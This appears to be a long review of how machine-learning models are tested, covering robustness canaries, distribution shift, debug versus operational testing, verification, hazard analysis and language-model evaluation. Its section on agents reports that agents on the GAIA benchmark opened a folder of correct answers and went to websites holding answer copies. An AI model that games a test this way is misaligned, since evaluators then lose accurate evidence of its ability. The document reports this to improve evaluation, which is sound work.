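Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, investigated what the average hides. They mainly used CIFAR-10 and three training methods that defend against attacks. Before training, they picked 1% of the training images that a reference model easily confused, and gave each one the wrong label that the model rated most likely. These mislabelled images are the *canaries*. After training, they took the canaries whose wrong label the new model had learned, and searched for a small change to each image that would make the model predict the correct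 label. Each colour value could change by at most 8 out of 255, the same limit as in the ordinary attack.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, test images | Attack success, ordinary images | Attack success, learned canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three defences differ by at most three points on robust accuracy but by as much as 27 on the canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic weaknesses.

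The gap between the last two columns is hard to interpret because they record different events. An ordinary attack pushes a correctly classified picture into a wrong class. The canary attack pushes a picture of, say, a cat out of the wrong class that the model had memorised for it and into the cat class, where the rest of the training data would place it. That may be easier, and the paper's own comparison of selection methods supports this. With TRADES, when the researchers chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, the attack still succeeded on 52% of the learned canaries. About half of the gap between ordinary images and canaries therefore appeared without any search for weak spots. Only 88 random canaries had learned labels, however, so the 52% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

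The comparison between defences has a similar problem. Models trained with Madry had learned 67% of the canaries and those trained with TRADES had learned 98%, so the surviving canaries may differ in difficulty. The audit shows that models with similar robust accuracy can behave very differently on inputs chosen another way, but its headline figure is also an average, over canaries instead of test images.

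Jung and Szyller also tested two *certified* defences, which supply a proof that no change within a certain radius of a given input can alter the answer. No canary attack succeeded inside a certified radius. Under one of the defences, randomised smoothing, the average radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, so the guarantee covered a much smaller area around canaries. Each certificate is a worst-case guarantee for one input and its surroundings, but the reported share of test images that have a certificate is an average over the test set.

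### One model, two verdicts

The choice of reference distribution for a test on shifted data matters most when reasonable choices give different results. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a 2026 paper by Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, measured how often this happens with language models. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The team gave each model 128 training examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and then tested it on seven other datasets. The table shows results for three of them, each averaged over three training runs.

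| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI (many genres) | SciTail (science exams) | PAWS (scrambled words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| SmolLM 3B | 97.3% | 90.5% | 62.6% | 76.3% |

OPT 30B did no better than guessing on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but can differ in meaning, yet a tester who used only MNLI would conclude that it handles unfamiliar text fairly well. The choice of dataset also changes which model looks best, since OPT 30B is first by 14 points on SciTail and last by 20 on PAWS.

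These differences might only reflect how good each model is in general. To control for this, Boglioni and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness on each shifted dataset at several points in its training. They then checked whether a model doing unexpectedly well on one dataset was also doing unexpectedly well on another. For SciTail and PAWS, the correlation was 0.83 in SmolLM 3B and −0.54 in OLMo2 32B. So the relation between two test sets depends on the model, and a good result on one can't substitute for a result on the other.

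The correlations come from repeated measurements within three training runs, so their exact sizes are unreliable. The study covers a single task and no model larger than about 32 billion parameters. SmolLM, the newest of the three families, had more consistent results across datasets than a similarly sized OPT model, which suggests the problem may shrink as models improve. The differences in the table are still too large for a tester to ignore, although PAWS is a less direct test of this task than MNLI or SciTail because it was designed to test paraphrase recognition.

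### Why keep a distribution at all?

There is still a case for measuring expected error, because many decisions depend on how often a model fails. A regulator comparing driverless cars with human drivers has to know the rate of serious crashes for each, since both will have some. A list of failures can't supply that rate, because its length depends on how hard the testers looked as well as on how bad the model is. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) argues that tests designed only to find errors don't estimate accuracy in use, and so provide no threshold for deciding when a model is ready for release.

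An expected loss also doesn't have to treat all failures alike. The cost-weighted error gives a missed pedestrian more weight than a misjudged can, and the weights can depend on the surrounding context too.

A test set can also contain a higher proportion of rare cases than the model will encounter in use. DeepEST, a method from Guerriero and colleagues, starts with a large pool of unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. It mostly selects examples for labelling that seem likely to cause an error, for instance because the model's confidence is low or the example is unlike the training data. It also selects some examples at random and corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, it estimated accuracy about as precisely as existing sampling methods and found between 5 and 30 times as many errors with the same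 number of labels.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for language models on school mathematics. They turned individual problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered heavily around particular values. In one template about juggling balls, about 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which values caused failures and sampling those more often, the team needed up to 156 times fewer model runs for an equally precise estimate. They could then distinguish between models that all looked perfect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

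A search for failures and an estimate of their frequency can even share the same tests. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, write the two aims side by side, with f(x) now standing for the severity of the model's error on input x:

$$S=\int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_\lambda=\{x : f(x)\ge\lambda\}$$

The expected severity of a model's errors, S, depends on a distribution p(x) over inputs. The set X_λ contains the inputs on which the error is at least as severe as a threshold λ, and its definition does not use p(x). ProEval can estimate S or find inputs in X_λ. For either aim, it uses earlier models' results to predict where a new model will do badly, then chooses or writes test inputs. It needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a score to within one percentage point, and it found failures two to five times as often as other methods that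 use a language model to write test inputs.

### What is left of the criticism

These replies resolve the complaint about equal weights, at least in principle. Testers treat every example and every failure alike out of habit, and they could weight them differently while still using expected loss. Hutchinson's survey suggests that few researchers had done so by 2021.

The complaint about corner cases is harder to answer, because testers can only give extra weight to failures that someone has anticipated or observed, and oversampling can only draw from inputs already in the pool. DeepEST samples only from its pool of operational data. Kim and colleagues' method starts from a handful of observed failures and has nothing to learn from if the first samples contain none. The team also left out combinations of model and template in which failures were too rare to measure. ProEval goes furthest because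 it writes new inputs, but it bases its predictions on other models' scores, which favours failures that resemble known ones.

The estimate also still depends on the chosen distribution, however efficient the sampling. Kim and colleagues define their failure rates for templates in which every combination of values is equally likely, but real users don't pick numbers that way. If the fraction 2/7 came up twice as often in real questions as in the template, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem would be roughly 80% higher than the estimate, and the estimate's narrow margin of error would not account for the difference.

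A weighted average also requires a moral judgement that a tester may not want to make. If a missed pedestrian counts 1,000 times as much as a trivial error, a new model that misses one more pedestrian but avoids 1,001 trivial errors counts as an improvement. Hutchinson and colleagues object that such harms may not belong on one scale. Raising the weight only changes how many trivial errors it takes to offset a missed pedestrian. A tester who thinks no number of them should do so needs a separate limit on missed pedestrians.

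The recommendations about process and records still apply, because they don't depend on the choice of distribution or loss. If a company published only gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem, its users wouldn't know that one fraction caused most of the failures. With a record of the failed tests, they could check that fraction themselves.

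## What can be tested without a reference distribution?

A tester without a reference distribution can't estimate an error rate, but can still ask whether a model ever breaks a stated requirement. If S is a set of inputs on which the model must work, the claim under test is

$$\text{for every } x \in S,\quad f(x)\ \text{meets the requirement}$$

One counterexample, however rare in use, refutes the claim that a model meets a requirement on every input. For example, a driving model might be required to detect every pedestrian a careful driver could see, and missing one such pedestrian at night would show that it fails the requirement. Passes are harder to interpret, because an untried input may still violate the requirement. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, note that only exhaustive testing can prove the absence of faults.

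The tester no longer has to say how common each input is, but must choose S and state the requirement.

### Requirements written as tests

Software engineers often test a program by comparing what it does with what it should do, without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language processing with CheckList, a method and a software tool. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. The table shows one example of each type and how often three companies' sentiment analysis services failed it in November 2019.

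| Type of test | Example of a requirement | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replacing one place name with another in a tweet does not change its sentiment | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
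| Directional expectation: a change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" does not make a tweet more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The invariance and directional tests are modelled on *metamorphic tests*, which engineers use when they can't easily say what a program's output should be. The tester applies a known change T to an input and checks how the output changes. If s(x) is how positive the model rates a tweet, the requirements in the last two rows are roughly

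$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(T(x)) \le s(x) + 0.1$$

where 0.1 is a tolerance for small fluctuations. Neither needs a label, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run these tests on unlabelled tweets to airlines. A tester of the driving models could similarly darken daytime photographs of pedestrians and require the model to keep detecting them. That might expose model A, which misses every pedestrian at night, without a single labelled night image, provided the darkened pictures look enough like real ones.

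Metamorphic tests can't replace tests with known answers. A model that calls every tweet negative passes all the invariance tests.

Behavioural tests can also expose weaknesses that ordinary accuracy hides. A version of BERT adapted to judge film reviews was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the simple tests in which the negation came at the end. The held-out sentences may often have contained other clues to the right answer.

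To see whether the method helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered at least worth fixing. The six who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who received both the list and tools for generating sentences from templates found 6.2. A Microsoft team that had already tested its sentiment service extensively found many new bugs in a session of about five hours.

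The failure rates measure how often a service fails on sentences built from the templates, not on the texts its users write. Google's 90.4% failure rate would matter little to a customer whose texts rarely put a negation at the end. Passing a test also doesn't show that a model has the tested ability in general. The commercial services passed simple fairness tests by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

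### Why does a search find what sampling misses?

People can write tests only for weaknesses they think of. A search algorithm can look for others by trying an input, measuring how close the model came to failing, and using the result to choose the next input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains geometrically why such a search can find failures that random sampling misses.

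An image made of n brightness values is a point in a space with n dimensions. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly, and a tester adds Gaussian noise to it, changing each value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions, so the error rate μ on noisy copies is Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

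$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1, and 1% of the noisy copies fail, then d is about 0.23. The noise as a whole moves the image much further, by about σ√n.

| Number of values in the image | Distance to a typical noisy copy | Distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

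The nearest failure is about 167 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. Reaching it would move each value by only 0.0006 if the change were spread evenly over the picture.

Random noise of that size would practically never reveal the failure, because almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary. With σ at 0.0006, the boundary is 388 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is less than 1 in 10^32,000. A search algorithm can instead calculate the gradient, the direction in which the model's score for the right answer falls fastest, and follow it straight to the boundary.

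As the error rate in noise falls, the nearest failure moves away from the original image slowly. If only one noisy copy in a million failed, the nearest failure would still be 0.48 away. A tester would need about three million noisy copies without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, and a search could still find a failure close to the original image.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors a search could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Most results were close to the predictions. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the search found an error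 at 0.024.

They also used a theorem that holds for any shape of boundary. If at least 1% of the noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to its nearest error is at most 0.23. For a given error rate, no boundary shape gives a larger median distance than a flat one.

A model can therefore have a low error rate even when there is a failure nearby. Sampling measures how often the noise causes errors, and the search measures how close the nearest error is. The formula links the two for Gaussian noise, but it doesn't convert a model's error rate on ordinary test photographs into a distance.

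### Searching with an imagined simulator

Searching takes more compute when each attempt requires a long simulation. Testers can train a fast predictor of failure on records from the system's own training and use it to choose which cases to run, as Uesato and colleagues did for their simulated humanoid. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a recent version of this method to test three simulated agents, which park a car, keep a humanoid upright and drive around a track.

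Each test starts from a configuration, a list of numbers that describes the situation. For parking, 24 numbers give the target space, the car's starting position and the spaces that other cars occupy. Earlier predictors learned to go directly from these numbers to a pass or a failure. DreamTest uses a *world model*, a network trained on step-by-step records to predict what happens next. From a new configuration, it predicts the agent's action, the resulting state, the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. It then repeats the process from the predicted state. After K imagined episodes, the configuration's score is

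$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t w_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

where w is the predicted probability that episode k ends at step t, and ŷ is the predicted probability of failure if it does. Suppose an imagined drive has a 20% chance of ending at a sharp bend, with a 90% chance that this is a crash, and otherwise ends at the finish with a 10% chance of failure. Its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

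In the simplest search, an ensemble of ten world models scores 3,000 configurations in about 30 seconds, and the tester runs the 50 highest-scoring ones in the real simulator. A wrong prediction wastes a run but can't create a false failure, because the simulator determines the result. The table gives the average number of new failures in 50 runs, excluding configurations already recorded as failures during training.

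| Task | DreamTest with its best search method | Best rival predictor and search method | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4 at most |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | Less than 1 |

DreamTest's lead on the humanoid could be due to chance. The best search method also varied between tasks, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which to use. When a genetic algorithm started from known failures on the driving task, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures it found per run were exact repeats.

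These counts don't estimate how often an agent fails. The humanoid fell in 43% of the runs that DreamTest selected, but in only 6.6% of the runs that Xu and colleagues repeated from starting positions in its training log. They use the scores only to rank configurations, because they showed the world model extra failures during training. The number of failures also overstates the number of separate problems. In one analysis, an average of 12.2 driving failures fell into 4.8 groups with similar behaviour.

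A search can also help testers find failures with fewer physical tests, though it misses many. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which images a classifier would get wrong after they were displayed or printed and then photographed. They digitally corrupted each image in several ways and ranked the images by the probability the classifier still gave to the right answer. Across 44 classifiers, testing the riskiest 20% of images found an average of 67% of the failures on mildly altered screen photographs and 45% on printed ones. Random selection would find about 20%.

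No matter how good the predictor is, it can search only the situations that the configuration can describe. The parking configuration, for example, has no number that represents a child walking behind the car, so the search cannot include that situation.

### Proving that no input fails

Verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a region breaks a requirement. The simplest method uses the ranges of the inputs to calculate the range of possible outputs. Suppose a model answers "pedestrian" whenever 3x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the region contains all inputs with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest value of 3x₁ − x₂ in this region is 3 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8. This proves, without running the model, that it answers "pedestrian" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

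In a network with many layers, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons both output max(0, x), and the final score is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But if x runs from 0 to 1, a method that treats the neurons separately allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. It can then show only that the score is at least −0.9, so it fails to prove that the score is always positive.

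An exact verification method considers whether each neuron is on or off. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good algorithms can rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network as the size grows. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) concludes that complete verification over everything a system may meet in use is not feasible for images and video, but is much easier for small models with a few sensor readings as inputs.

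*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can verify some image networks with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to one image at a time. The largest language models are many thousands of times bigger.

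Randomised smoothing, one of the certified defences that Jung and Szyller audited, works on larger networks because it doesn't analyse their neurons. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, with p above one half, no change smaller than

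$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. With σ at 0.1 and p at 99%, r is 0.23, the same distance as in Ford's formula. For an ordinary network with a flat boundary, a failure lies at that distance. For the smoothed classifier, none can lie closer. The tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each image can need 100,000 runs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change smaller than 0.5.

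A proof about small changes doesn't cover large ones. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small worst-case changes. On pictures with severely altered contrast, it was right 55% of the time, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network without that training. To verify a wider range of inputs, a tester would need a formal description of that range. Nobody has a formula that separates all images of pedestrians from all other images, and Mohseni and colleagues note that formal specifications are generally infeasible for models that learn their task from examples.

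### Does neuron coverage show that testing is complete?

If testers can't obtain a proof, they need another way to judge whether they have tested enough. Software engineers often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's statements that their tests have run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

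Low code coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't expose a bug in a statement that it never runs. The analogy to neural networks is weak because nearly all of a network's calculations run on every input, and what it has learned depends on how neurons act together. If one neuron responds to darkness and another to people, a picture of an empty street at night and one of a pedestrian at noon would cover both neurons, but would not test whether the model detects a pedestrian at night. If a network has 300 neurons and each can exceed the threshold, full coverage takes at most 300 inputs, and sometimes only one. Those inputs would test a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

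In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test sets to increase neuron coverage. These sets revealed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and pushed the networks' predictions towards fewer classes. Testers can use coverage to describe how they exercised a network, but it is poor evidence that they have found most of its failures.

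### Starting from the harm

Hazard analysis starts with the harm that a system could do and works back to its causes. One common method, *failure mode and effects analysis*, lists how each part of a system could fail, why, with what effect, and how to detect or prevent the failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend it to the connections between parts. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part may seem to work when tested on its own.

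A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what such an analysis can catch. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to avoid reacting to false alarms.

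The investigators named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. More labelled images might have improved the classifications, but they would not have removed the design assumption about where people cross or the delay before braking. An analyst who asked how the car could hit a pedestrian would probably have listed someone crossing mid-block. One simulation of that scenario could then have tested everything from detection to braking.

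The international standard ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions are inadequate for a situation even though no part has broken. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe and look for unknown ones to analyse and test. They can never find every unknown scenario, so they also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument depends partly on how often such scenarios occur, which can't be estimated without a reference distribution.

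### Finding many bugs may not help

Software reliability researchers had already raised a serious objection to judging tests by the failures they find. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared two testing approaches by how reliable a program is after programmers fix every failure the tests find. *Debug testing* looks for inputs that seem likely to cause failures. *Operational testing* draws inputs at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use.

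In their model, a program has several separate groups of failing inputs, and one fix removes one group. Group i causes a failure in a share q_i of uses, and each debug test has a probability d_i of hitting it. After T tests, the expected probability that the program fails in one use is

$$\text{debug: } \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T \qquad\qquad \text{operational: } \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

Suppose one bug causes a failure in one use in 1,000, and 100 others each cause one in ten million. Each debug test has a 0.5% chance of hitting any particular minor bug but only a 0.001% chance of hitting the major one. After 1,000 tests, the debug testers will have fixed about 99 bugs but lowered the expected failure rate by only 2%. Operational testers running the same number of tests will usually find one bug or none, but they have a 63% chance of finding the major one, so the expected failure rate falls by 63%.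 Frankl and colleagues call this situation "the debugger's nightmare".

One of their own examples shows that the choice also depends on how the tester measures success. A program has one bug that causes a failure in 1% of uses and five that each cause a failure in 0.1% of uses. Each approach gets six tests. The debug testers are certain to find four of the five rarer bugs and have a 1% chance of finding each of the other two.

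| | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one bug | 8.7% | 100% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 1.44% | 1.09% |
| Chance of a failure rate of 1% or less | 5.8% | 2.0% |

Debug testing gives the lower expected failure rate, but operational testing is more likely to reach a target of 1%.

The objection is weaker for bugs that rarely cause failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses and an expert's tests each have a 1% chance of triggering it, 300 of those tests have a 95% chance of finding it. The same number of operational tests would have about a 0.03% chance. Frankl and colleagues accept that, for very rare failures, only debug testing has some hope of improving a program further. Operational testing could measure the improved program's reliability, but it would take an infeasible number of tests.

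They also measured a bug's importance only by how often it causes a failure, as they acknowledge. A bug that kills someone once in ten million uses would count as minor in the first example, though a developer might rightly fix it first. They suggest applying the analysis separately to failures of different severity.

Their model also assumes that fixes never introduce new failures, which is optimistic, especially when a fix means retraining a neural network.

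### One safety argument from both kinds of test

A search shows that a failure is possible, and operational testing estimates how often failures occur. The table lists what each method could contribute to the case for a driving model.

| Question | Evidence | Does it need an operational profile? |
|---|---|---|
| How could the car injure a pedestrian? | Hazard analysis | No, though likelihood may help to set priorities |
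| Does the model detect a pedestrian as the light, clothing and position vary? | Behavioural tests and search | No |
| Can any change within a stated limit hide this pedestrian? | Verification | No, but it needs an exact limit |
| How often does the car miss pedestrians at night in this city? | A random sample of night drives | Yes |

Researchers can also combine a search for failures with a count of how often the relevant conditions occur, to estimate a failure rate without waiting for enough failures to occur naturally. Suppose a search finds that a model misses half of all pedestrians who are pushing a bicycle at night. The search can't show how much this matters in a particular city, but observers there can count these pedestrians. If one night pedestrian in 2,000 pushes a bicycle, the model will miss one in 4,000 for this reason. A random test with 3,000 night pedestrians would have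 a 47% chance of including no such miss.

The order of testing can matter too. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, debug testing gives the lower expected failure rate after 400 tests, but operational testing does better after about 1,300. By then, debug testing has probably found the one bug it is good at finding and is unlikely to find the others. Testers won't know the crossover point in advance, but they can switch to operational testing when targeted tests stop producing new kinds of failure. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) also proposes using the two together.

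A search that finds nothing can also support the argument if testers have measured how often it succeeds on a model with a known weakness, as with the expert red-team campaigns in Kaur's calculation.

Pan and colleagues recommend writing the whole argument down as what they call a *reliability case*. It defines what counts as a failure, states the conditions in which the system will operate, and presents the evidence about reliability under those conditions. It would also provide the public record of passed and failed tests that Rostamzadeh and colleagues wanted. The case should state what would make the evidence out of date, such as a new version of the model or its use in another city. After a software update, a developer can rerun every known failure in a simulator, perhaps overnight, but estimating again how often the car misses pedestrians would require another random sample of night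 drives.

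## What changes for language models and agents?

The reference distribution is harder to define for a general-purpose language model than for a driving model, whose developers know roughly which roads it will use. People use a language model to translate letters, check contracts and ask about rashes. An *agent*, which is a language model that acts through software tools, may also spend an hour editing files or issuing refunds.

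### What counts as in-distribution?

For a pneumonia classifier, P stands for the patients at the hospitals that supplied its X-rays. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to its better attempts at tasks. This second stage uses different data, including much text that the model itself produces. For a language model, a tester could reasonably take P to mean the web text, the reinforcement learning tasks or past conversations with users. A question about a new tax form might be common in one of these and absent from another.

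Developers rarely publish all their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how closely a test question resembles it. Researchers found the duplicate images in CIFAR-100 by comparing its training and test sets, but they can't do this for a model whose training data is secret. If a benchmark's questions and answers have been on the web for years, a high score might partly reflect memorised answers.

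Agents can also find the answers during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that this happened on GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks involve browsing the web and working with files. The agent could open a folder that contained the correct answers, and some file paths included the benchmark's name. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The Princeton researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common online copies. They couldn't disconnect the agent from the web because many GAIA tasks require it.

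A model's inputs also change after release when a company adds a tool, rewrites the model's standing instructions or updates the documents it searches, even if customers keep asking the same questions. Under the reliability case that Pan and colleagues recommend, developers should retest whatever such a change affects.

### How close are safety tests to real queries?

Kaur compared two suites of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One comparison measured shared words, giving more weight to unusual ones. The other used a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together.

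| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between safety prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between safety prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The safety prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some gap was inevitable, because the safety prompts are all harmful requests, while real queries cover every subject. A model's failure rate on the safety prompts is therefore a poor estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

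Kaur points out that a good adversarial suite could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, so a suite's distance from it does not show that the suite represents attackers badly. Checking that would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing suites.

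Adding more prompts of the same kind to a test suite doesn't show how a model handles other kinds. For example, a model might refuse every request in an English suite but comply with the same requests in another language. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to different versions of a request, and how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than known ones.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

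A language model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Let p_i be the probability that it succeeds on item i of a test with N items. Its expected score with one try per item, and the expected share of items on which all k independent tries succeed, are

$$\text{one try}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{all } k \text{ tries}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

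Researchers call the second measure *pass^k*. The similarly named *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, so it rises with more tries while pass^k falls or stays the same. Both models in the table score 97% with one try.

| | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item succeeds with probability 0.97 | 97% | Over 99.999% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
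| 97% of items always succeed and 3% never do | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An ordinary test with one try per item can't distinguish these models, although they need different remedies. Taking the majority answer from three tries would raise the first model's score to 99.7% but leave the second's at 97%. The developers of the second model could instead identify the failing items and send similar ones to a person.

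Repeating each item therefore shows whether failures are random or tied to particular items. But pass^k is still an equally weighted average over the test items, and four tries are far too few to reveal the very rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found by sampling each query 10,000 times.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied this measure to questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, chose the questions in several stages:

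1. They collected examples of simple mistakes by language models, many from social media, and sorted them into 23 skills.
2. They wrote new questions for these skills. To qualify, a question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. This left 321 questions.
3. They wrote four variants of each question, for example by changing the names or the layout of a picture. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. They could do this for 315 questions.
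4. Four people tried each original question without calculators or other aids. The researchers dropped 64 families, each consisting of a question and its variants, because fewer than three people had solved the original.
5. They dropped another 115 families after checking for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, then removed one variant from each remaining family.

The final 544 questions form 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image. The researchers keep 432 questions private so that developers can't train on them. Each of the 18 models tested answered every question six times without tools, and another model graded the answers. The researchers used the six tries to estimate the chance that four would all be correct. For example, five correct answers out of six give a chance of one in three, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no wrong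 answer.

The strictest measure, *family pass^4*, requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. The table shows the five best models by this measure and two others.

| Model | One try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
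| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% with one try, but averaged only 86% when they had to succeed on a whole family of four questions, made up of an original and its reworded variants. Repeating the same question caused little of that drop, lowering their average from 96.9% to 95.5%. The rest came from requiring success on four different questions. The originals and variants were about equally hard, so rewording didn't generally make a question harder. Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions had been independent, it would have scored 77.4% on families, close to its actual 80.5%.

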